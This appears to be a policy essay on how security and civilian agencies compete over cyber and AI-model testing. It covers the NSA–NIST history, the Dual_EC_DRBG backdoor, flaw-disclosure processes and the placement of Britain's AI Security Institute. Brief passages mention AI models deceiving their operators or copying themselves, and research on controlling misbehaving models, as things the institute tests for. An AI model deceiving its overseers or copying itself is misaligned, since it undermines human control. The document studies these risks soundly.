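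Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that presidents choose many of the officials who do the bargaining and decide whom to listen to, so blaming the bureaucracy can excuse the president. Similarly, if a prime minister wants the signals agency to have the hypothetical test and appoints people who agree, the meeting that follows may look like a bargain but settle very little.

### Does every agency want a bigger budget?

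The economist William Niskanen, who had worked in the US Defense Department, gave the simplest answer in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget because it brings salary, staff, prestige and patronage. The bureau knows what its work costs and the legislature funding it does not, so the bureau can offer a whole year's work for a single sum that the legislature must accept or reject as a whole.

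Suppose each test of a model costs $6 million. The first test of the year is worth $9.5 million to the legislature, and each further test is worth $1 million less than the one before. A well-informed legislature would buy four tests, because the fourth is worth $6.5 million and the fifth only $5.5 million. Niskanen's bureau would offer eight tests as a package. Eight tests are worth $48 million in total and cost $48 million, so the legislature is no better off than with none, and the bureau has twice the budget it would need for four tests. In his basic model, with straight-line demand and cost curves, the bureau always produces twice the efficient amount when cost limits its output.

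The evidence supports only part of this theory. André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected much of it in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991). Officials do usually ask for more money, but the evidence that larger budgets bring them better pay or faster promotion is much weaker. In the same volume, Niskanen narrowed his claim to say that officials want a larger discretionary budget, meaning the money left after they have paid for what the legislature expects. Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, argued that senior officials would often rather do interesting work in a small office near ministers than manage a large staff. Events in Britain gave his argument some support. After 1988, the government moved much of the civil service's routine work into separate agencies, and senior officials put up little resistance.

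Legislatures can also compare bids. If the standards body and the signals agency both offer to test models, neither can hide its costs as easily as it could if it were the only bidder, although classification would help the signals agency hide its own.

### Autonomy and unwelcome work

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought many agency heads would give up some money for autonomy. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he described autonomy as a fairly undisputed jurisdiction, with few rivals and few outsiders who can interfere. An agency that wants autonomy should look for tasks that nobody else performs and fight anyone who tries to take over its existing ones. It should also be wary of joint ventures, of tasks far from its main mission and of anything that will divide its supporters.

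His best-known example is J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for almost half a century. Hoover kept the bureau out of drug investigations, partly because he feared that dealers would bribe his agents. Drug work would have brought money and staff, so Niskanen's theory wrongly predicts that Hoover would have sought it. The FBI took on federal drug cases only in 1982, ten years after Hoover's death.

Wilson's theory predicts that agencies would want some kinds of work on the unreleased model and avoid others. The signals agency should want to use the model, since breaking into networks is close to its main work. It may be less keen to announce whether the model is safe to release, because that would mean arguing with companies, journalists and perhaps judges. The standards body should welcome the job of measuring the model but avoid any power to block a release, because the body depends on the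 developers' goodwill. The police might decline to take part if testing the model takes detectives away from cases.

The weakness of Wilson's theory is that an agency's main mission is easier to identify after it has chosen its tasks. If the police accept the test, a follower of Wilson can say that preventing computer crime was always part of their mission. The theory is more useful if someone first writes down the mission, based on evidence such as training courses and promotions, and then checks which tasks the agency accepts.

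### Reputation and turf

Hoover was also protecting the FBI's reputation. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter defines an agency's reputation as what its audiences believe about its distinctive abilities and duties. These audiences include legislators, courts, companies, scientists and the press, and they may admire different things.

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, had withheld approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The agency's standing rose sharply, and in 1962 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs work. Carpenter found that FDA officials had already been asking for such proof, much as Abbott's professions sometimes establish a practice before the law recognises it. *The promise of bureaucratic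 reputation approaches for the EU regulatory state* (Busuioc and Rimkutė, 2019) applies Carpenter's ideas to the European Union's agencies.

Reputation can explain why agencies cooperate in one area and quarrel in another. *Friend or Foe?* (Busuioc, 2015) compares Europol, which supports national police forces, with Frontex, a similar EU agency that supports national border authorities. National bodies cooperated smoothly with Frontex but strongly resisted Europol to protect their turf. Busuioc argues that agencies resist cooperation when it threatens what makes them distinctive. A detective who shares a good lead may see someone else make the arrest, whereas a border service with more arrivals than it can handle may welcome help. The comparison is evidence against the idea that agencies protect their turf in every area, but with only two cases, some other difference between police and border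 work could explain the result.

Agencies can even gain turf by working together. Zhong, in *A principal agent analysis of inter agency cooperation in EU border management*, found that EU agencies that cooperated after the 2015 migration crisis got more discretion than the legislature had given them. A joint test by the standards body and the signals agency might therefore expand the turf of both, and a minister should not assume that either has given up its claim.

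Reputation also gives agencies a reason to refuse the hypothetical test. If the model passes and criminals then use it to shut down a hospital, everyone will know which agency approved it, but probably nobody will notice if the test prevents an attack. Companies abroad may also doubt that the signals agency, which is known for hacking, wants their software to be safe.

### Agencies designed by their rivals

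Amy Zegart's *Flawed by Design* (1999) examines who designs national security agencies. Political scientists had mostly studied domestic agencies, which legislators and interest groups fight over. Zegart argued that national security agencies are different because their work is secret, few organised groups care about the details, and legislators win few votes by mastering them. In her account, this leaves the design to the president and the existing departments, and those departments have a strong incentive to keep a new competitor weak.

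The CIA is one of her three main cases. When the US government planned a central intelligence agency after the Second World War, the armed services, the State Department and the FBI all had their own intelligence work to protect. The National Security Act of 1947 made the CIA responsible for coordinating intelligence but gave it little power to make the others cooperate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, had a similar weakness because each service wanted to protect its independence. Congress did not substantially strengthen their chairman's authority until 1986.

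Rivals are not always responsible for an agency's weakness, though. The 1947 law denied the CIA police powers partly because members of Congress feared a secret police, which is a respectable reason. Zegart's argument may also fit AI less well than espionage, because large companies care who tests their models and can afford to lobby. If legislators created a new body to test the hypothetical model but gave it no power to demand access, a researcher would need the drafts and minutes to find out whether the signals agency, the developers or worried legislators had kept that power out of the law.

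### Rival predictions about a cyber test

The theories differ most clearly about a task that brings an agency both money and blame. Niskanen's agency head would take it, Wilson's would probably refuse, and Carpenter's would first ask which audiences would blame the agency. A task that brings neither helps less in choosing between the theories, because several predict that agencies will leave it alone. None of these writers made predictions about testing AI models. Bigo and Abbott write the most about how groups describe a problem, so predictions about language are more speculative when they are drawn from the other writers.

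| Theory | Who claims the test | When an agency declines it | How the agency describes the threat | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott: jurisdiction | Groups that can diagnose and treat the problem, especially those short of work | When its knowledge does not fit the problem, or it already has too much work | As a new case of something it already treats | An agency without relevant expertise wins the task and keeps it |
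| Bigo: the field of security | Security agencies whose old mission is shrinking or whose skills seem to transfer | Rarely | In terms of its own skills, and as connected to older threats | Agencies repeatedly refuse data or powers, or rank dangers outside their skills highest |
| Allison and Halperin: bargaining | Agencies whose heads take part in the decision | When the task conflicts with its essence, or its head trades it for something else | In line with the speaker's post | Officials' views do not follow their posts, or a leader decides without bargaining |
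| Niskanen: budgets | Any agency that expects more money | When no money comes with the task | As large, growing and expensive to deal with | Agencies refuse well-funded tests or compete for unfunded ones |
| Wilson: autonomy | Agencies whose main work resembles the test and who can run it alone | When the task is far from its mission, needs partners or makes enemies | As central to its mission if it wants the task, and as someone else's problem if not | Agencies seek shared, controversial tests far from their main work |
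| Carpenter and Busuioc: reputation | Agencies whose distinctive reputation would benefit | When failure would be visible or a partner would get the credit | In the terms for which its main audiences already respect it | Agencies readily share work that makes them distinctive, or seek tests likely to embarrass them |
| Zegart: agency design | Existing agencies, which also try to shape any new testing body | When a weak new body can do the work without threatening it | As something existing agencies can handle with better coordination | Existing agencies support a strong new body with power over them |

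## How was responsibility for computer security divided before AI?

In the 1980s the NSA and the National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Department body that became NIST in 1988, disagreed over which of them should protect the American government's computers. Congress decided in favour of the bureau. Within fifteen months the NSA regained much of its influence through a memorandum that the two agencies signed.

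### The directive and the law

The NSA traditionally protected classified information, while the bureau wrote computer standards for civilian agencies. Both had already been involved in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the bureau issued in 1977. A Senate inquiry found in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key. But around 1990 academics discovered a powerful new attack and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM and the NSA had known about the attack in the 1970s and kept it secret. The bureau was therefore poorly placed to tell which secret advice had weakened the cipher and which had strengthened it.

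On 17 September 1984 President Reagan signed a directive known as NSDD-145, whose title was *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of government computers and telecommunications, with power to review and approve all security standards. The National Bureau of Standards could issue only computer security standards approved by a steering group of cabinet members and other senior officials. The directive covered "sensitive" unclassified information as well as classified information. But the NSA could not examine another department's facilities without permission from that department's head.

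The privacy group EPIC later obtained a memo by Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes him as writing that the "NSA engineered" the directive and so removed the bureau from the job. Brooks was only one official writing after the fact, but his memo records from the inside a kind of motive that scholars of agency rivalry usually have to infer.

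The NSA also had a good argument. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies. All 25 were vulnerable to abuse, and only two provided adequate training, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report on the bill that became law. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), GAO called the directive a positive step. Lieutenant General William Odom, the NSA's director, told the committee that giving the bureau the same work would create a duplicate programme for civilians.

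Opponents of the directive worried about who would be in charge. The committee that wrote policy under it had 22 voting members, 12 of them from defence and intelligence bodies. The committee's chairman, Donald Latham, answered that the steering group above it was entirely civilian. That was true when he testified in February 1987, but until a few months earlier John Poindexter, a serving vice admiral, had chaired the group as Reagan's national security adviser.

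Poindexter had also done the most to turn people against the arrangement. In October 1986 he issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), whose definition of sensitive information extended to economic, agricultural and industrial interests. Raymond Kammer, the bureau's deputy director, told Congress that it covered any data that anyone would spend money on. The president of Mead Data Central, which sold online access to news and legal records, feared that restrictions would halt his industry. Separately, bankers complained that the NSA had announced it would not recertify DES, the cipher they used to move money, after 1988. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy in March 1987 after negotiating with the congressional committees.

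Congress passed the bill anyway, and Reagan signed the *Computer Security Act of 1987* on 8 January 1988. It made the bureau responsible for standards protecting sensitive unclassified information in federal computers, but excluded classified systems and certain military and intelligence systems. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines only to the extent it judged them suitable. The President could overrule a standard, but he could not delegate that power, and he had to notify Congress and publish the decision.

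In Abbott's terms, Congress divided the labour by type of information and gave the NSA an advisory role on the civilian side. The bureau could have lost less visibly, under proposals to make it use guidelines written by the NSA. *Issue Update on Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, published in 1995 by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, quotes a second House committee on these proposals. The committee reasoned that the bureau would have kept formal responsibility for computer security but handled only physical and administrative measures, because nearly all research at the time concerned technical security.

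### What the agencies agreed in 1989

The two agencies then had to decide how to carry out the law. Vice Admiral William Studeman, Odom's successor, signed a memorandum of understanding on 23 March 1989, and Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, signed it the next day. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) reprints the text.

NIST and the NSA each chose three members of a six-person working group. The group had to review techniques for protecting sensitive civilian information before NIST made them public, to check that they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not resolve an issue within 60 days, either could refer it to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and it could then go to the President. The agencies were to take "no action" in the meantime. The NSA had no formal veto, but it could hold up a project for two months or more by disagreeing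 with it.

In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) told a House subcommittee on GAO's behalf that NIST appeared to have given the NSA more than the consultative role Congress intended. Under the memorandum, a dispute could reach the President before the Commerce Department had issued a standard, and without the notice to Congress that the Act required. NIST also agreed to accept the NSA's security ratings of computer systems without evaluating the systems itself. The memorandum listed research that the NSA would carry out but none that NIST would.

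NIST officials read the document more narrowly, saying that the review applied only to proposed research in new areas. Kammer told the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) that it "provides a structure for discussions" when civilian and national security concerns conflict. Socolar replied that even on this reading the NSA could seriously delay work that NIST thought worthwhile. He also acknowledged that the wording might matter less than what Commerce did with its authority, which nobody could yet know.

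NIST probably signed mainly because it was short of money and technical skill, and so could not refuse the NSA very often. Kammer had told Congress in 1987 that the NSA had technical skills the bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire. In fiscal 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, NIST had $4.5 million of its own for computer security and another $2.0 million from other agencies, mainly the Defense Department. Outside money had paid for about 30 to 40% of the work since 1990.

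In 1990 a new presidential directive limited the NSA director's role as National Manager to national security systems, and NIST (1991) told federal agencies that the division of responsibilities was now clear. But the two agencies' joint products suggested that their responsibilities still overlapped. NIST issued the standard for the Clinton administration's Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher. The government kept copies of the keys so that investigators could listen to calls when they had legal authority. Few companies wanted the chip. AT&T, which had built it into a telephone device, announced a rival chip in January 1995 for which the government would not hold keys.

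In November 1994, officials serving the Security Policy Board, a new White House body, proposed bringing unclassified computer security back under a central committee, co-chaired by the Defense Department and with the NSA as secretariat. They acknowledged that this contradicted the 1987 Act, and suggested a new definition of "national security related information" to ease the transition. The civilian arrangement survived, and a 2002 law confirmed NIST's responsibility for federal systems outside national security.

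### The cost of trusting the NSA: Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST's dependence on the NSA led to problems with a standard for random numbers. Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published four approved methods for generating random numbers. Two came from the NSA, including one called Dual_EC_DRBG.

The method uses a secret number, called the state, and two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply a point on such a curve by a number, but practically impossible to recover the number from the result. At each step the generator multiplies Q by the state and releases most of the result as its random output. It then multiplies P by the same state to get the next state.

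Suppose that whoever chose the points secretly knows a number d such that P = d × Q. He sees one block of output, which is state × Q with 16 bits missing, and tries the 65,536 possible ways to complete it. He multiplies each valid candidate by d. For the right one,

d × (state × Q) = state × P,

which gives him the generator's next state. A little more output tells him which candidate was right, and from then on he can predict everything the generator produces.

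Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility at a conference in 2007. According to *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015), the people developing the standard already knew about both the possible back door and a slight bias in the output, but had not fixed either properly. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, gives several reasons. NIST relied on the NSA for knowledge of elliptic curves that its own staff lacked, and the editors ignored or played down outside criticism. The committee editing a parallel industry standard included a champion of the method and wanted existing products to comply. The NSA co-authors were named only in the acknowledgements, so readers could not easily see that the agency was involved.

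NIST kept the method until September 2013, when newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened it, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The mathematics proves that someone could have known d, but not that the NSA did, and the agency has never confirmed that it knew d. But Kelsey notes that there was a known way to choose P and Q that would have proved nobody had a back door, and apparently nobody ever used it.

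Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reported that only 66 of 401 validated implementations included the method, and just six relied on it alone. But the security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used software toolkit, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a secret contract to do so. Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, had used the method with its own value of Q. In 2012 intruders changed that value in Juniper's code, which would have let them read supposedly private traffic. Juniper didn't discover the change until 2015.

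The NSA lost credibility as well. It later offered two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, to the International Organization for Standardization. Reuters reported in 2017 that delegates from allied countries, including Germany and Japan, were resisting them partly because of Dual_EC_DRBG. The organization dropped the proposal in 2018, though the ciphers may have been sound.

NIST told users to abandon the method and asked its outside advisory committee to investigate. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) reported that the experts found NIST had too little in-house knowledge and trusted the NSA too much. NIST quoted the committee as saying that the institute may take the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". NIST had been legally free to reject that advice since 1988, but it didn't have enough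 cryptographers to know when it should.

NIST completed new procedures in March 2016. It now has to name NSA contributors and can consider NSA algorithms only after public analysis. Kelsey thought such procedures would mostly not be enough without more independent expertise and a different culture.

### Homeland Security, the FBI and Cyber Command

The 1987 Act concerned standards. As attacks over the internet increased, the US government also needed to watch networks, help victims, catch intruders and perhaps strike back, and it divided these jobs among several agencies. The Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003, became responsible for coordinating the defence of civilian networks before it had the staff to do so.

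Rod Beckström, a technology entrepreneur, took charge of the Department of Homeland Security's new National Cybersecurity Center in March 2008. The centre was supposed to coordinate the government's cyber defence. He resigned a year later in a letter to Janet Napolitano, the department's secretary. He wrote that the NSA "currently dominates most national cyber efforts" and controlled his department's efforts through the staff it lent, the technology it supplied and a plan to move his centre to the NSA's site at Fort Meade. He thought that an intelligence agency's culture was wrong for the work, and that letting one organisation monitor all the top government networks threatened democracy. He also wrote that his centre had received only five weeks of funding in a year.

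Beckström had lost the contest he was describing, so his letter is not a neutral account, but parts of it were easy to check. Just before Beckström resigned, Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence, had told Congress that the NSA should have a larger role because it had the best people. Beckström also blamed his own department and the White House budget office for the missing money, so NSA ambition cannot explain everything. In April 2009 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said publicly that his agency did not want to run cybersecurity for the government. Wilson's theory of autonomy would predict that reluctance, since responsibility for every civilian department brings constant blame, but Alexander might have said the same thing if he had wanted the job.

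In June 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered the creation of US Cyber Command to defend military networks and carry out operations in foreign ones. It shared the NSA's site, and from 2010 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, led both organisations, an arrangement known as the "dual hat". He could now decide whether to order an attack on a foreign network or spy on it instead. That year Gates and the homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, also signed an agreement to exchange staff. This gave Homeland Security access to the NSA's expertise, while Homeland Security formally remained in charge of defending civilian networks.

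A presidential directive of July 2016 divided up the response to a serious cyberattack. The FBI leads the investigation, Homeland Security helps the victim recover, and the Director of National Intelligence's staff coordinate intelligence. CISA took over Homeland Security's part in 2018. These jobs can conflict. In July 2021 a criminal gang locked the computers of hundreds of businesses through software made by Kaseya. The *Washington Post* reported that the FBI obtained the key that would have unlocked them but kept it back for almost three weeks to avoid warning the gang of a planned operation. An agency whose only job was to help victims would presumably have handed over the key at once. The gang disappeared before the FBI could act.

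### Cyber agencies inside and outside intelligence

Britain deliberately put its main civilian cyber defence body, the National Cyber Security Centre, inside GCHQ, an intelligence agency. The centre opened in October 2016 and combined GCHQ's information security arm with smaller teams from elsewhere in government, including the national computer emergency team. GCHQ was attractive because it already had the skilled staff and could see what foreign hackers were doing. The centre got a public London office and a chief executive who talked to the press, to make it easier for companies to deal with an otherwise secret organisation. GCHQ still breaks into foreign networks, so its director is responsible for both defence and hacking.

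France created ANSSI, its national cybersecurity agency, in July 2009 and placed it under the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. A separate service, the DGSE, handles foreign espionage, and the armed forces handle military cyber operations. In a 2018 review, the French government contrasted this separation with the American and British model and defended it, arguing that companies and citizens accept help more readily from an agency that does not spy. As an exception to the separation, a 2013 law lets designated state services, including ANSSI, enter the computers behind an attack to understand and stop it.

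Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) opened in 1991 under the interior ministry. It grew out of the cipher office of the BND, the foreign intelligence service. The BSI still had a dual role after leaving the BND, because the interior ministry also oversees the federal police and the domestic intelligence agency, which both want to get into suspects' devices. In 2015 the news site netzpolitik.org published documents indicating that BSI staff had helped the federal police develop surveillance software. Critics have since called for the BSI to be more independent of the ministry.

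One explanation for the differences is that agencies tend to stay where their first experts worked. Britain's experts were in GCHQ, and France's were already in the prime minister's secretariat. Germany is an exception because it moved its first experts elsewhere. Stefan Steiger's *Cybersicherheit in Innen- und Außenpolitik* (2022) compares Germany with Britain and focuses more on how each state understands its duties. Both governments claim to protect their citizens, but they must also guarantee civil liberties. In Germany, the constitutional court and memories of past surveillance give that second duty more weight. This explanation seems plausible, but a comparison of two countries cannot separate the effect of national memory from that of their other differences.

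Sergei Boeke compared the Netherlands, Denmark, Estonia and the Czech Republic in *National Cyber Crisis Management* (2018). He found that each faced two choices: whether to put its emergency response team inside the intelligence community, and whether to concentrate its experts in one unit or spread them across sectors. Denmark put its team inside military intelligence. The Netherlands built a looser network in which government and companies took part more or less as equals. Boeke explains the effects of these choices, especially on who shares information with whom, better than the reasons for them. Governments can also change these arrangements. In 2024 Sweden put its national cyber centre under its signals intelligence agency, while Denmark was arranging to move much of its own centre's civilian work to a new ministry.

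### Deciding which flaws to keep

Separating the agencies does not remove the conflict between attack and defence, because the government still does both. The conflict is sharpest when an official finds a software flaw that the manufacturer does not know about. The government can tell the manufacturer so that everyone can repair their computers, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on a foreign ministry, leaving everyone else exposed.

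The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where an "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The process dates from 2010, but few outsiders knew about it until 2014, when the government denied having known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic. The White House published the rules for the process in November 2017.

An agency that finds a new flaw reports it to a secretariat, which informs the others. They have five working days to say whether they have a stake. Those that do then try to agree on whether to disclose the flaw. They consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how useful it is for intelligence, and how disclosure would affect companies and allies. If they cannot agree, a board with members from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and the CIA,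 decides by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Each year, the board reviews any flaw it has kept secret.

This gives defenders a vote they wouldn't have if the NSA decided alone. But the secretariat is in the NSA. In 2016, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who had both worked on cyber policy in the White House, proposed moving it to Homeland Security, but the 2017 rules left it where it was. The rules also exempt some flaws, such as those that a foreign partner or a seller has supplied on condition of secrecy. Britain has a similar process, which GCHQ made public in 2018. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, chairs the senior committee.

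EternalBlue is the usual example of the danger of keeping software flaws secret. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA used this hacking tool against Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft about the flaw only when it feared that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers group published EternalBlue in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals, which had to cancel operations. Former officials told the newspaper that the tool had produced extraordinary intelligence, but outsiders cannot weigh that benefit against the harm to patients.

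The risk of keeping a software flaw secret depends on how often someone else finds it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 flaws from a private collection and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of such flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, who used public records of flaws in browsers and other software, put the rate at 15 to 20% a year. Secrecy looks fairly safe at the lower rate, but at the higher one, if a government held 100 flaws, criminals or foreign services would soon find many of them. Neither team could examine the government's own collection.

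The US government has said little about its record of disclosing security flaws. The NSA claimed in 2015 to have disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its review. That percentage doesn't show how dangerous the withheld flaws were, or how long the agency had used a flaw before disclosing it. Under a reporting law, the Director of National Intelligence later stated that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had reviewed and kept secret in earlier years. The published figures did not include the number of flaws still secret.

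### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

The closest parallel with AI testing is the relationship between NIST and the NSA. CAISI is part of NIST, has little money and needs other agencies' knowledge of foreign hackers. Someone who read only the 1987 Act would have thought the civilian body was in charge, and would have missed the 60-day clause and the Defense Department's contribution to the budget. For AI testing, the equivalent details would be in agreements between agencies on who must approve a result before publication and what happens while they disagree. Timing would matter even more for AI, because the 1989 memorandum allowed twice as long for a first attempt to settle a dispute as the June 2026 order allows for a whole period of early access to a model.

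In 1987, Congress undid a President's division of responsibility for computer security, and it could do so again. It had help from banks, engineers and database companies, which had commercial reasons to prefer a civilian agency.

The comparison is weaker on the government's power to compel. NSDD-145 and the Act dealt mainly with the government's own computers, which a President or Congress can regulate directly, while frontier models belong to companies, which submit them for government testing voluntarily. The companies also have much of the technical knowledge, so CAISI can ask a developer for a second opinion on the NSA's advice, although the developer has an interest in the answer.

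Outsiders would find it much harder to catch a mistake in a classified test of an unreleased model than in a published standard, because only a small circle of people could repeat the test. Shumow and Ferguson needed only the standard itself to see what was wrong with Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST still took six years to act.

The rules for software flaws would help with only part of the problem. The government can keep a flaw secret, at least until someone else finds it, but it can't do the same with a model that a company intends to sell. The existing process could cover flaws that a model discovers during a government test, but its designers assumed that flaws would arrive slowly enough for a board that normally meets once a month. A capable model might find more flaws in a week than the government disclosed in all of 2023, and other people with similar models would probably soon find many of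 the same ones.

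## How were the British and American AI institutes placed among security agencies?

In 2023 Britain and the United States each gave the testing of frontier models to a civilian department, but security agencies were involved from early on. British security officials advised the country's single testing body, and some went to work there. American security agencies were to run their own classified tests, while the civilian institute ran unclassified ones.

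### A start-up in the science department

The British institute began as a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. The taskforce belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then two months old. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to both the department's secretary of state and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

In its first progress report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". It also named seven members of an advisory board, including three from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were two AI researchers, a family doctor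 and one of Sunak's representatives for that autumn's AI summit. GCHQ therefore had an advisory role in British model testing before the institute existed. The taskforce also announced a partnership with Trail of Bits, a private security firm, to work on cyber risks. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) may have helped too, but it was not on the published list of partners.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI would test advanced AI systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. It was not a regulator, and would neither decide whether a company could release a model nor certify any model as safe.

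The department expected AISI's first tests to cover four areas. One was "dual-use" capabilities, meaning useful skills, such as knowledge of chemistry, that also help criminals or attackers. Another was AI's effect on society, including biased answers, loss of privacy and harm to democracy. AISI would also try to break models' safeguards and look for signs that people could lose control of a model, for example because it could deceive its operators or copy itself.

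DSIT's paper devoted one sentence to the defence and national security community, promising that AISI would draw on the community's expertise. But the paper also argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because such tests need "access to very sensitive knowledge". For example, if a chatbot gives instructions for making a nerve agent, the tester needs an expert who can tell whether they would work, and most such experts are in defence laboratories. That is a good reason to involve security agencies in the most dangerous tests, but it does not explain why a science ministry should be in charge of them.

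The breadth of AISI's work explains more about why it was placed outside GCHQ. GCHQ could judge whether a model can break into a network, but checking whether the same model is unfair to job applicants was not obviously part of its job. AISI also had a diplomatic task. It housed the staff for an international scientific report on AI, which Yoshua Bengio was leading with a panel from the countries at the summit. China was one of those countries, and it would probably have been uneasy about a secretariat inside a British intelligence agency.

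### What changed with the name

Labour won the election of July 2024, and on 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign ministers. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks that the new name was meant to reflect: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also got a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

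Kyle said in the same press release that AISI's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that it had concentrated on security from the start. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which included bias and discrimination in one of its four areas for testing. They may more accurately describe how AISI's researchers had spent their time.

The new name also used "security" in a different sense, to mean the security of the country and its citizens. In 2023 DSIT had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt or steal them, and AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing deliberate or accidental harm from AI. Under those definitions, a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon is a safety problem.

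The government made its fullest case for the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, though he cited no survey. He had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, whether or not anyone could download them. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a very capable free model a month earlier. Other parts of his department would deal with bias, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on checking AI products. Kyle also accepted that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

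The argument about capabilities is the strongest of these. The reassurance about bias is weaker, because the scheme Kyle named supports people developing remedies for discrimination and, unlike AISI, they do not get to examine frontier models before release.

Kyle also said that AISI worked with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI. He said it also drew on the NCSC's cyber security expertise and worked with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government had announced in November 2024 to study how AI changes cyberattacks and the defence against them.

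The AI Now Institute, a New York research institute that studies the power of technology companies, criticised the partnership with Dstl. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, it took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. Several large AI companies had recently announced that they would supply their models for such uses. AI Now objected partly on security grounds, arguing that frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities that could make them a threat to the state that relies on them.

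Kyle's letter describes Dstl's task as assessing what models can do in science and does not mention choosing models for the armed forces, so it does not go as far as AI Now feared. But Dstl's main purpose is to give those forces better technology, and neither the letter nor the press release explains how AISI would keep the military's wish to use the models from influencing its findings. A civilian department can have much the same problem. The press release that announced AISI's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services, while AISI was testing Claude for dangers.

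The evidence is mixed for the broader criticism that AISI gave up safety work when it dropped "safety" from its name. The AI Security Institute's page about itself, which dates from August 2026 or later, still gives alignment (whether models behave as intended) and the control of models that don't as examples of its research. The page also lists work on how AI could influence people's views, which used to come under effects on society, but it doesn't mention bias or discrimination. So AISI kept its work on losing control of AI, which many safety researchers care about most, and dropped the subjects furthest from the interests of security agencies.

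### GCHQ, MI5 and the Cabinet Office

In autumn 2025 AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a more senior post at DSIT, and Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported the change, which AISI confirmed to the publication. The UK government's biography, *Adam Beaumont*, adds that he had led an AI research lab and worked on crises during major terrorist incidents.

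Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw this as a further step towards security and defence and away from safety. Transformer similarly expected closer partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Those are reasonable guesses, but a director's previous employer is weak evidence of who decides what an institute tests. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Beaumont went back to GCHQ in August 2026 and that Henry de Zoete, a company founder and former government adviser on AI, became director. For most of a year, then, a GCHQ official ran the body that sees companies' unreleased models. He was well placed to know which hacking skills mattered, and he had more reason than an outsider to think about what GCHQ would want.

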